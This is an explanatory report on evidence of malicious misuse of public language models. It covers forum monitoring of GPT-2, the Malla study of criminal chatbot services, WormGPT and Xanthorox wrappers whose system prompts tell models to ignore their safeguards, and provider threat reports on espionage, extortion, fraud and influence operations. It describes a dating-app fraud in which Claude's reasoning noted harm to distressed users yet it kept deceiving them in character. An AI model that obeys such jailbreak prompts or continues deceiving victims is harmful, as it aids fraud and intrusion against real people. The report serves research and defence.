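# Are malicious actors already misusing public language models, and would we know?

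## What is being asked, and what did the first watchers find?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and this process adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions fit that writing well. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from eight million web pages. OpenAI's later GPT models, and rivals such as Anthropic's Claude, work on the same principle but also follow instructions, write computer code and operate other software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

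Some of those people mean harm. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it listed the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get passwords or other sensitive data. Malicious misuse here means using a model intending to harm someone. It includes a fraudster who has a chatbot write to a victim, because the fraud only works if the victim loses money. It doesn't include a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, which breaks the school's rules but isn't intended to harm anyone. Harm caused by a model malfunctioning is a separate subject, a distinction Bengio and colleagues also make.

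### Two kinds of public model

"Publicly available" models can be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and anyone who opens an account can use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Claude and the main GPT models are hosted. An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Examples include Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

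The difference decides who is in a position to see misuse. Every request to a hosted model arrives at the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect it, look at what else the account has done and shut the account down. The developer of an open-weight model gets nothing back after the download. (A company that rents out an open-weight model on its own servers can see its customers' requests, but then the model is a hosted one for those customers.)

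OpenAI (2024) told the NTIA, a US government agency seeking comments on open weights, that the company and Microsoft had found government-linked hacking groups using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had disrupted their operations. It wrote that if the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the developer. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted models, but the technical point still holds. Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that nobody can recall the copies once they are released.

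So the company that hosts a model has records of its misuse, whether or not it looks at them or publishes what it finds. When a model is downloaded, there are no central records, and outsiders have to learn of misuse from what the user says or from the harm it causes.

### Four questions

People who ask whether criminals use language models tend to be asking several questions at once, and evidence can settle one of them without settling the rest.

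Does malicious misuse happen? One well-documented case is enough for a yes.

The amount of misuse is far harder to establish, because that takes both a count and some idea of what the count leaves out. Bengio and colleagues report that cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. Most of the data researchers have come from databases of reported incidents, so a rise can mean more crime, more reporting, or both.

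Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more harm an actor does with AI than the same actor would have done without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) breaks uplift down into the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Nobody can observe uplift directly in a real case, because nobody can see what the same attacker would have done without the model. Researchers can estimate it in an experiment by giving one group the model and another group only a baseline such as internet access, but the participants are volunteers rather than criminals.

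*Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how the company closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models to translate technical papers, find errors in code, research targets and draft text that was probably meant for phishing. OpenAI judged that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for such work beyond what tools without AI already provided. The evidence at the time therefore showed that state hackers were misusing the models, but not that the models made them much more dangerous.

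Whether outsiders would see misuse depends on the kind of model and the kind of actor. Finding no misuse is strong evidence that there was little if the search would have detected most of it, but a search that would have detected very little could find none when there was almost any amount.

### Three tiers of actor

OpenAI made the first serious attempt to work through these questions for a GPT model. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible malicious users of GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources, and judged how easily a watcher could observe each tier.

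| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they might do | How observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | People with few resources, acting from ideology or curiosity | Feed a system malicious prompts, or corrupt the data it learns from | Often easier, since such people plan and talk on public forums |
| Moderately skilled | People with some programming ability who are willing to build a malicious product | Build spam tools, fake news generators, or bots for forums and social media | Often easier, for the same reason |
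| State-backed | Highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, which security analysts call advanced persistent threats (APTs) | Run sustained campaigns; the most likely to have both the means and the motive | Hard, even with expert help |

Actors with little skill could still do harm. The 2019 report's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that based its replies on what users wrote to it. Internet trolls sent it offensive phrases until it produced offensive posts, and Microsoft withdrew it. That sort of attack is public, but a state-backed group has good reason to hide its work. Solaiman and colleagues listed both nation states and sophisticated criminal groups among the actors who are difficult to observe.

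In this scheme, the more dangerous actors are harder to observe. OpenAI considered the top tier the most likely to misuse GPT-2 but could learn the least about it. The company said that it could not devote significant resources to such groups and that governments and specialist security firms were better equipped to track them.

The 2019 tiers have also become a poorer guide to who can do serious damage, though they remain useful for telling who talks in public and who does not. They were based on the assumption that skill roughly indicates who can do such damage, which was reasonable in 2019. Anthropic's investigators wrote in September 2026 that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI now supplies much of the expertise that lone attackers used to lack. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and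 March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration (roughly, getting AI to carry out the many steps of an attack together) had replaced technical skill as the line between low-risk and high-risk actors.

### Watching the forums, 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions during 2019, from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so the company treated each smaller one as a trial for the next. The delay gave OpenAI time to look for misuse and other researchers time to work on defences. In August, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to release the largest.

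GPT-2 was an open-weight model, so once a version was out, OpenAI had no record of what anyone did with it and had to look elsewhere for signs of misuse. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, consulted security experts, and talked to policymakers in defence and intelligence. They monitored the forums because they expected people to talk about a tool before or while building it, so that public discussion would give early warning of private development.

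They found some forum users discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a small number stating explicit plans. But the discussion had declined by the time of the May release, and the participants showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the burst of interest to press coverage of the February announcement. Later discussion turned to spam and phishing, where senders need many messages and expect few replies. At the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen no one writing code or documentation for such uses and no instances of misuse, and summed up its finding as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

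One plausible reason for the lack of observed misuse, apart from any difficulty in detecting it, is that GPT-2 was awkward to use for harm. By OpenAI's account, it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on familiar topics, and it needed a good deal of human supervision to produce convincing template messages consistently. Solaiman and colleagues expected this to change once somebody built an easy public interface for producing text in bulk. They compared such an interface to LOIC, a simple program for flooding websites with traffic, which had let unskilled people carry out real attacks. They called this a substantial threat and said its timing was hard to predict.

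Meanwhile, research partners at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist). The model then produced propaganda broadly consistent with each ideology. The experiment showed that a determined group could misuse the model this way, but not whether any extremist had tried.

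I think the negative finding should have changed people's views somewhat about the two lower tiers, but hardly at all about the top tier.

The forums were a sensible place to look for people who boast, swap tools and ask each other for help, and the search found no sign that those people were building anything. Even for this group, the test was short and undemanding. The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 had been public for about three months when OpenAI decided to release the largest version. OpenAI had shared the largest only with selected partners, although more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues did not publish how many forums or posts they had examined, so nobody could estimate how much the search was likely to have missed.

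OpenAI acknowledged these limits. Its May update listed "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" among the factors in its release decisions. The November report repeated that the findings did not rule out misuse by actors at the scale of nation states, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It gave no details, and the experiments may have been defensive. Still, this was the only sign of activity in the top tier, and it did not come from a forum post. OpenAI's 2024 comment to the NTIA stated the finding without these caveats, saying that the company "did not observe significant misuse effects" and that this had given it the confidence to release the full weights.

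### The GPT-3 paper, 2020

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model, used the same tiers and extended the monitoring to forums and chat groups where people discuss malware and computer fraud as well as misinformation. It reported significant discussion of misuse after GPT-2's first release, then fewer instances of experimentation and no successful deployments. The discussion rose and fell with media coverage of language models, which suggests that anyone using the volume of forum talk as a gauge would be measuring news coverage more than plans for misuse.

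State-backed groups "do not typically discuss operations in the open", so Brown and colleagues asked professional threat analysts whether the groups' operations had changed. The analysts had seen no discernible difference since GPT-2's release in operations that could gain from using a language model. They judged that the technology might not be worth a large investment yet, because nobody had shown convincingly that it was better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling what a model wrote about were at an early stage. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time. A person still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow.

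This is better evidence about the top tier than any forum could provide, but it is more about how much language models would help these actors than about whether they use them. If a propaganda office replaces a hired writer with a model that writes about as well, its costs fall but its output looks the same. Analysts who study the output would notice a large gain in quality or volume but could easily miss this substitution. The paper also came out shortly before outside customers could use GPT-3, so its findings on misuse in the wild concerned GPT-2 and similar models.

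### What a provider could see

Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered the model through an API from June 2020. OpenAI (2020) explained that this was partly because misuse is difficult to prevent once a model is open, whereas a provider can review applications before they go live and cut off customers who cause harm. The API also let the company observe its users, which it could not do with GPT-2.

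The results looked very different from those of the forum watch. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things OpenAI had not expected, or had not expected to be common, such as sending spam for dubious medical products. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had capped the length of the model's output because it feared long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

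GPT-3 was more capable and easier to use, and OpenAI's count included attempts as well as conduct that may not have been malicious in the sense used here, such as role-playing racist fantasies. We therefore can't conclude that the forum watchers missed hundreds of cases. But the contrast shows how much a finding depends on the watcher's vantage point, and how risky it is to search only for the misuse one already fears.

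Malicious actors are already using public language models. In 2023 people could still claim that nobody had documented this, but providers have published cases regularly since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) marked two years of such reports, and Anthropic's latest, from September 2026, covers seven areas of harm. It is still unclear how much malicious actors use these models and how much of that use anyone else can see.

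## Would people using a model for crime say so?

A common way to find out what people do with a model is to look at what they have built with it. App galleries, code repositories such as GitHub, the pages where developers publish models, and press coverage all amount to lists of known projects. Suppose that a list like this contains hundreds of writing aids and customer-service bots and nothing illegal. It is tempting to conclude that nobody is using the model for crime. According to the non-disclosure argument, that doesn't follow:

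1. A project usually gets onto the list because its builder chose to disclose it.
2. Builders of lawful projects tend to gain from publicity, which brings them users, investors and job offers.
3. Builders of illegal projects risk arrest. They may also lose their accounts, and they give their targets time to prepare countermeasures.
4. Illegal builders therefore disclose far less often, and a list may contain none of their projects even when many exist.

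Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be.

| Kind of project | Number that exist | Share disclosed | Average number on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Illegal | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

In this imaginary population, one project in eleven is illegal, but only about one listed project in 600 would be. If each builder decides independently whether to list a project, the list would contain no illegal projects about 61% of the time. Somebody looking at such a list couldn't easily tell whether illegal projects were missing from it or didn't exist.

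The result depends heavily on the 0.5% disclosure rate, and nobody knows the true rate. At 0.5%, 1,000 illegal projects would put five on the list on average, so finding none would be evidence against there being that many. At 0.01%, the list would usually include none of the 1,000.

The argument removes one reason to think there is no crime, but it isn't evidence that there is any. Used carelessly, it could defend any claim about hidden misuse, because the person making the claim would expect a lack of evidence. But the third step is a factual claim about how lawbreakers behave, and it is wrong for some of them.

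### Sellers have to advertise

People who sell crime tools need customers to be able to find them. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this trade, using data from 2023. They examined 212 malicious applications built on language models, which they call "Malla". These applications fall into two very different groups.

The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023, and used 145 keywords to look for language models. They filtered the results with GPT-4 and checked the remainder by hand, which left 25 advertisements for 14 commercial services.

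The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where people can publish chatbots built on somebody else's model. Keyword searches found 749 projects, and a text classifier picked out 571 whose public descriptions looked suspicious. The researchers asked each of these for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, making every request three times. They counted a project as malicious if at least one attempt produced something usable.

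These 198 projects count against the non-disclosure argument, which predicts that we would find almost nothing in public galleries like Poe and FlowGPT. The malicious projects on FlowGPT were even used more on average (about 10,600 times each) than a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones (about 3,800). However, publishing a chatbot that will write malware is much less risky than using malware on a victim. Most of the projects were still available in March 2024, months after the researchers had reported them to both websites. Some builders may only have wanted to show that they could get round a model's rules. Lin and colleagues could establish what the chatbots would produce, but not what their users did with it.

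The researchers traced the tools to eight models. Six were hosted: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 from OpenAI, and Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k from Anthropic. The other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were open-weight models derived from Meta's Llama. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 public projects. To identify the models behind the commercial services, the team read source code and watched network traffic where it could. This was inconclusive for three services, so the team trained a classifier to recognise the style of six candidate models, and the results agreed with the evidence it already had. Most of the tools therefore sent their requests to companies that could see them.

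About 93% of the 212 tools offered malicious code or could produce it. The same was true of phishing emails for 42% of the tools and scam websites for 17%. The commercial services cost up to $199 a month, and the more expensive ones were not clearly better. When the researchers asked EscapeGPT ($65 a month) for malicious code, two thirds of its responses contained code that compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a working program. Only 22% of the responses from BadGPT ($120 a month) did.

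Results were worse on harder tasks. The team asked nine services for programs that would exploit two known flaws in one piece of software. They received 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. In a separate test, 83 paid participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails that the tools had written, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5. They also mistook more than a third of genuine emails for phishing. These results describe the models of 2023 and are a poor guide to what a similar service could do with a current one.

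Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that criminals had used the tools. None of the malicious code the researchers generated with the tools matched anything previously reported to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware and keeps a record of them. They also compared the phishing material with 71 real emails and 36,343 real web pages and found no close match. This was a weak test, since a model writes something different each time and 71 emails is a tiny sample. Still, after examining 212 tools in detail, the researchers did not connect any real attack to them.

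### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT was the most notorious of the 14 services, and its history helps explain why other criminals keep quiet. In 2023 a seller calling himself "Last" advertised it on HackForums, an English-language hacking site, as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. After the press took an interest in July, Krebs on Security (2023) identified him through his earlier pseudonyms, which HackForums lets people look up. The first one led to social media accounts in his real name.

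The seller's advertising brought him customers, but it also led to him being identified within weeks as a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. He talked willingly about the service. He said that about 200 customers had paid, that it used GPT-J 6B (an open-weight model), and that it was no different from other uncensored AI or a jailbroken ChatGPT (one prompted to ignore its safety rules). By then the description on the service's Telegram channel was "uncensored, not blackhat", and he said he had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime. On the forums, though, he still promised malware that most antivirus programs would miss. He closed the service that August, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026).

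Lin and colleagues found 84 payments, totaling $28,325, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. These payments are better evidence of demand than an advertisement, but they don't establish that the buyers used the tool or even received it. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never got access to any of them. Other buyers also complained of paying and not getting access.

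The researchers obtained working copies of nine of the 14 services. None of the nine had its own model: two were just jailbreak prompts, six ran on OpenAI's models and one ran on an uncensored version of Llama 2. Three other services took the researchers' money without providing a working copy. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal, and they never obtained DarkBARD. Forum users had reported both DarkBERT and DarkBARD as scams.

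Other sellers later took over the WormGPT name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two versions that appeared on BreachForums, another criminal site, in October 2024 and February 2025. Researchers at the security firm Cato Networks found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on xAI's hosted model Grok. Both were wrappers, programs that pass the customer's request to somebody else's model. The sellers had added a system prompt, standing instructions that the customer doesn't normally see, telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

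At the end of 2025, criminal AI services still usually relied on other companies' models. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found no criminal group selling a model that it had built itself and ran on its own computers. Jailbreaking a commercial model is much cheaper than training a competitive one. They also describe KawaiiGPT, a free wrapper on GitHub that relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2.

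Rapid7 reported similar findings in its June 2026 survey. FraudGPT is still on sale, now as a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models, and many of the smaller brands are short-lived services that exist to profit from the hype. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, emphasizes the exceptions. It argues that some of these products are more than jailbroken public models because their makers removed the safeguards during training. The two views are compatible, since a seller can retrain an open-weight model without building one from scratch. No one has published a count of how many of the 2026 services are wrappers or frauds, so we can't be much more precise than saying that most are wrappers and many are frauds.

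New names have continued to appear among the AI services marketed to criminals. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reported on MessiahGPT in August, and Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reported on Luciferus in September. In October, Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, described an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys and is also sold on criminal forums. An API key is a code that a provider uses to identify which customer to bill, so the tool's requests appear to come from the customer whose key was stolen.

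Xanthorox is a more complicated case because its developer was open about almost everything except the model. The developer started advertising it on criminal forums in February 2025, at $300 a month, and supported it with a website, a GitHub page and YouTube tutorials. In the advertisements, the developer claimed that it was a purpose-built model running on their own servers.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* and found that it wrote effective malicious code but couldn't search the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws. Its system prompt told the model to disregard all rules, which would be an odd instruction to need if its owner fully controlled the model. When they asked the chatbot what it was, it answered that it was Google's Gemini Pro, and Google confirmed to them that Xanthorox had been using its models.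 According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the service relied on several commercial AI products, and Google disabled the accounts linked to it.

The developer thus publicised the service but concealed the one fact that would have allowed Google to shut it down. The developer also said that Xanthorox was meant for ethical hacking and security research, and its terms of service forbade illegal use. Someone compiling a list of AI projects could easily have recorded it as lawful. The simple version of the non-disclosure argument leaves out the possibility that a lawbreaker can disclose a project and lie about its purpose.

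An advertisement for a crime tool is weak evidence that anyone is committing crimes with it. The seller may have no product, or the product may offer buyers nothing they couldn't get from ChatGPT. A lack of advertisements would be equally weak evidence that criminals weren't using language models, because most of them don't need a special product. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found that people in the cybercrime underground have mostly adopted mainstream, legitimate tools.

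### Reputation, victims and mistakes

Forum members also talk about AI to impress each other. Sophos' *AI in the underground* gives examples from spring 2026. A member called "Snow", with more than 400 posts and 600 positive reactions, announced a marketplace for stolen company data that supposedly used machine learning to sort the files. "ApexDev" promoted a tool called Apex AI for card fraud and malware, and ran competitions offering $50 for tools that other members built and shared.

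Sophos had not checked whether these products worked, and it warned that sellers use AI as a marketing theme. One seller offered a new version of Cobalt Strike, an established program for controlling computers after a break-in, and emphasized its connection to Claude. Sophos thought such features mainly add convenience. People who want to look advanced will tend to overstate their use of AI in forum posts. The posts also leave out anyone who prefers to experiment in private, as Sophos thinks some threat actors do.

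Scammers and extortionists have to contact their victims, which exposes the crime but usually not the use of a model. A person who receives a phishing email can't normally tell whether a model wrote it, and the sender has no reason to say.

Sometimes the material criminals produce contains clues that a model helped make it. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found COINBAIT, a set of web pages that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange to steal login details. The pages loaded images from Lovable, an AI website builder, and the code contained long, explanatory log messages of the kind models often write. But specialists had to examine the code to notice these clues, and a more careful criminal could have removed them.

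Google first observed another campaign in December 2025. Criminals got chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write instructions for fixing common computer problems, with a malicious command as the supposed solution. They published the conversations using the chatbots' sharing feature and bought advertisements to bring people to them. Victims who trusted the chatbot copied the command and installed malware that stole their data. The conversations had to be public for the scheme to work, but the criminals themselves stayed hidden.

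Other cases come to light because somebody makes a mistake. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that an Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script and pasted in the whole script, including the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used the information to disrupt the group's operation. Outpost24's *Unmasking EncryptHub* describes a criminal who had help from ChatGPT and left part of his server open to anyone. One of the exposed files started the investigation. Kathir's *Researchers Discover Cybercrime Server Containing AI Tools, Phishing Kits and Stolen Data* (September 2026) reports on another criminal server that its operators had left exposed.

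A data breach can expose buyers who never chose to reveal themselves. SOCRadar found a forum post offering what the poster said was the user database of WormGPT.AI, one of the services reusing the WormGPT name, with more than 19,000 accounts. The poster dated the theft to February 2026. The operators have not confirmed it, but Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* reports that a sample looked consistent with real user records. If the data are genuine, they suggest far more interest than the 200 customers that the original WormGPT's creator claimed, though some account holders may have signed up only out of curiosity.

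Mistakes are valuable evidence because they don't depend on anyone wanting attention. But they overrepresent careless people, who make more of them. In the Iranian case, only Google could see the mistake, so the public learned of it only because Google decided to publish.

### Which kinds of misuse stay quiet

How well the non-disclosure argument works therefore depends on what publicity does for the person misusing the model.

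| Effect of publicity | Examples | What outsiders are likely to see | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misuse needs it | Selling crime tools or stolen AI accounts; seeking a reputation on forums | Advertisements and boasts, many of them exaggerated | Mostly not |
| The misuse can do without it | Phishing, fraud and extortion | The crime, but rarely the model | Yes for the use of a model, no for the crime |
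| Publicity harms the misuse | Espionage, covert propaganda, private development of malware | Very little, unless somebody slips up or a provider publishes what it found | Yes |

A single operation can belong in more than one row. Xanthorox's sellers needed to advertise it but keep its supplier secret. A fraudster might boast about a clever prompt on a forum and mention it nowhere else.

When misuse depends on publicity, finding no sign of it is evidence that it is rare. If Lin and colleagues had searched nine criminal markets and found no AI services for sale, they could reasonably have concluded that the open trade was very small, because sellers who hide from researchers also hide from most of their customers. Some services could still have been sold in invitation-only channels.

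We can learn almost nothing about fraud and extortion from a gallery of AI projects, because a fraudster who writes messages with an ordinary chatbot hasn't built a project. Victims and their banks can supply evidence of the crime, but someone still has to establish that a model was involved.

The argument is strongest for operations that publicity would ruin. A covert propaganda campaign loses much of its value once readers know who is behind it, and a target that learns of an espionage operation can shut the spies out. The people running these operations include state-backed groups, the top tier in OpenAI's 2019 scheme. They probably disclose their projects voluntarily at a much lower rate than the 0.5% in the example, so finding none of those projects on a public list should barely change anyone's estimate of how many exist.

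## What malicious use have the companies that host models documented?

People who use a hosted model leave records with its provider, even if they tell nobody what they are doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish some of what they find in those records, and their threat reports are the most direct public evidence of malicious use.

Anthropic published the broadest report in September 2026. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is mostly a commercial dispute. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of copying Claude's abilities without permission, but their aim was to build a better product rather than to harm anyone. Apart from one distillation case, all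 of the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its strongest ones, Fable and Mythos.

### Intrusion and extortion

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a Russian-speaking espionage group that included an operator who went by "JackPoterz". Anthropic judged the group's methods and targets to be consistent with Russian state espionage. It also said its findings fitted public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the US and British governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This attribution is fairly confident, but Anthropic did not say outright that Midnight Blizzard was responsible.

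The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

Claude did much of the group's engineering and some of the breaking in. The group had built workflows around AI agents, models that operate other software and take many steps towards a goal without waiting for a person. Some agents registered web domains, set up servers for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Others checked whether security products had started recognising the group's malware. When one did, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and tested it again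 until no product flagged it. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

When a defender learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker usually has to spend time on a new one. Anthropic argued that, "at least in theory", the rebuilding loop shifts the burden back to the defender.

The people Anthropic calls GTG-50014 wanted money. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. They used separate tools, but Anthropic connected them through similarities in their methods and aims.

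One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left in it. Another broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of that work. The criminals also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying.

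Criminals stole and ransomed data in these ways before they had AI. According to Anthropic, the agents let them work through systems they often didn't understand and attack many victims at once.

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European parties, media and think tanks for a month using stolen API keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had breached at least 14. One breach yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker then built a search service on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. Anthropic did not identify the hacker or report any link to an organisation.

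### Fraud

The fraud case in the September report involves a China-based app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were Claude playing a character. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026.

The studio also paid real people per message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on video when a user grew suspicious. When they sent text messages, another company's model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. Users had a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more. Anthropic published no estimate of how much users lost.

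None of this was visible in any single conversation. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. In a few exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but it still answered in character. Anthropic traced some accounts to the studio's employees and published the apps' names and web domains, so the attribution to a single operator looks solid.

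OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that a romance scam very likely run from Cambodia targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service, aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to the messaging app Telegram, where scammers using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. A few scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

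The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. It had the same difficulty with a second operation, also very likely from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to impersonate lawyers and offered to recover fraud victims' money. But the FBI and one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about that scam.

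OpenAI has continued to find such groups. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, whose schemes included romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation.

### Covert influence

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations run by governments, state media, private firms, domestic political operators and an exiled opposition movement. One of the most elaborate promoted the interests of the United Arab Emirates, and Anthropic linked it with high confidence to UAE government officials. Its operator used Claude to run a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, publish reports under the copied identity of a human rights organisation, and profile 18 members of the European Parliament. The operator also used Claude to compile dossiers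 on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

The operator had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic's overview refers to testimony delivered at a live session, but its account of the case says the company couldn't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

OpenAI reported two more state-linked campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The Russian campaign, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

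Both companies grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A grade of 1 means the content stays within one community on one platform. The table compares some of their cases.

| Operation | Reported by | Who ran it | What the model did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | One person, plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition | Wrote posts in batches of 50 to look like grassroots opinion | 1 |
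| About 70 fake news sites aimed at six continents | Anthropic | A French advertising agency, for unknown customers | Wrote and rewrote articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Campaign for the UAE | Anthropic | An operator linked to UAE officials | Wrote testimony, reports and dossiers | 3 |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | A Russian speaker linked to an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group | Wrote scripts and staff contracts, and advised on whom to fire | 4 |
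| "No Bell", aimed at sub-Saharan Africa | OpenAI | A user probably in Russia | Wrote pro-Russian articles and social media posts | Low 4 |
| "Dark Clark", aimed at Latin America | OpenAI | Operators in Russia | Mainly wrote internal reports | 5 |

Dark Clark, the operation with the widest reach and the first that OpenAI has rated at level 5, made little use of AI to produce its content. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign material. They mainly had ChatGPT write reports to an unknown superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to fake leaked documents, but that much of what the research centre published seems to have been the original work of local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

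An operation's reach depends more on how its content is distributed than on the use of a model. Anthropic found the widest genuine audiences where state media carried the content, and little or no real engagement with most of the rest. OpenAI found that posts from the same AI-generated batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and thought this depended mostly on the popularity of the account that posted them. A high rating therefore shows that an operation spread, but is very weak evidence of how much the model helped.

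The operators' claims of success are also somewhat unreliable, because people writing to a superior have an incentive to exaggerate. But these internal reports are often the best evidence a provider has of what happened after the content left its platform.

### Surveillance

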